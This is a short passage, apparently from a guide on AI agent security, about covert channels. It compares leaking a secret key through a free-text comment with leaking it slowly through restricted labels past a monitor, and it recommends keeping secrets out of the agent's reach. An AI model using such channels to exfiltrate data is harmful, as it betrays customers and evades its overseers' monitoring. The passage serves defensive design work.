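An agent could fit a 256-bit secret key in one line of a free-text comment, but would need 86 labels to send the same key. With a limit of one label per report, it could still leak the key, but only slowly, and the monitor would have many chances to notice.

For most developers, covert channels are a minor concern, because an attacker will use the comment field if it is open. They matter more when the data is valuable enough to justify a patient attack, or when many customers' agents share one machine. In either case, the most dependable protection is to keep the secret out of the agent's reach, because the agent can't leak data it never had.
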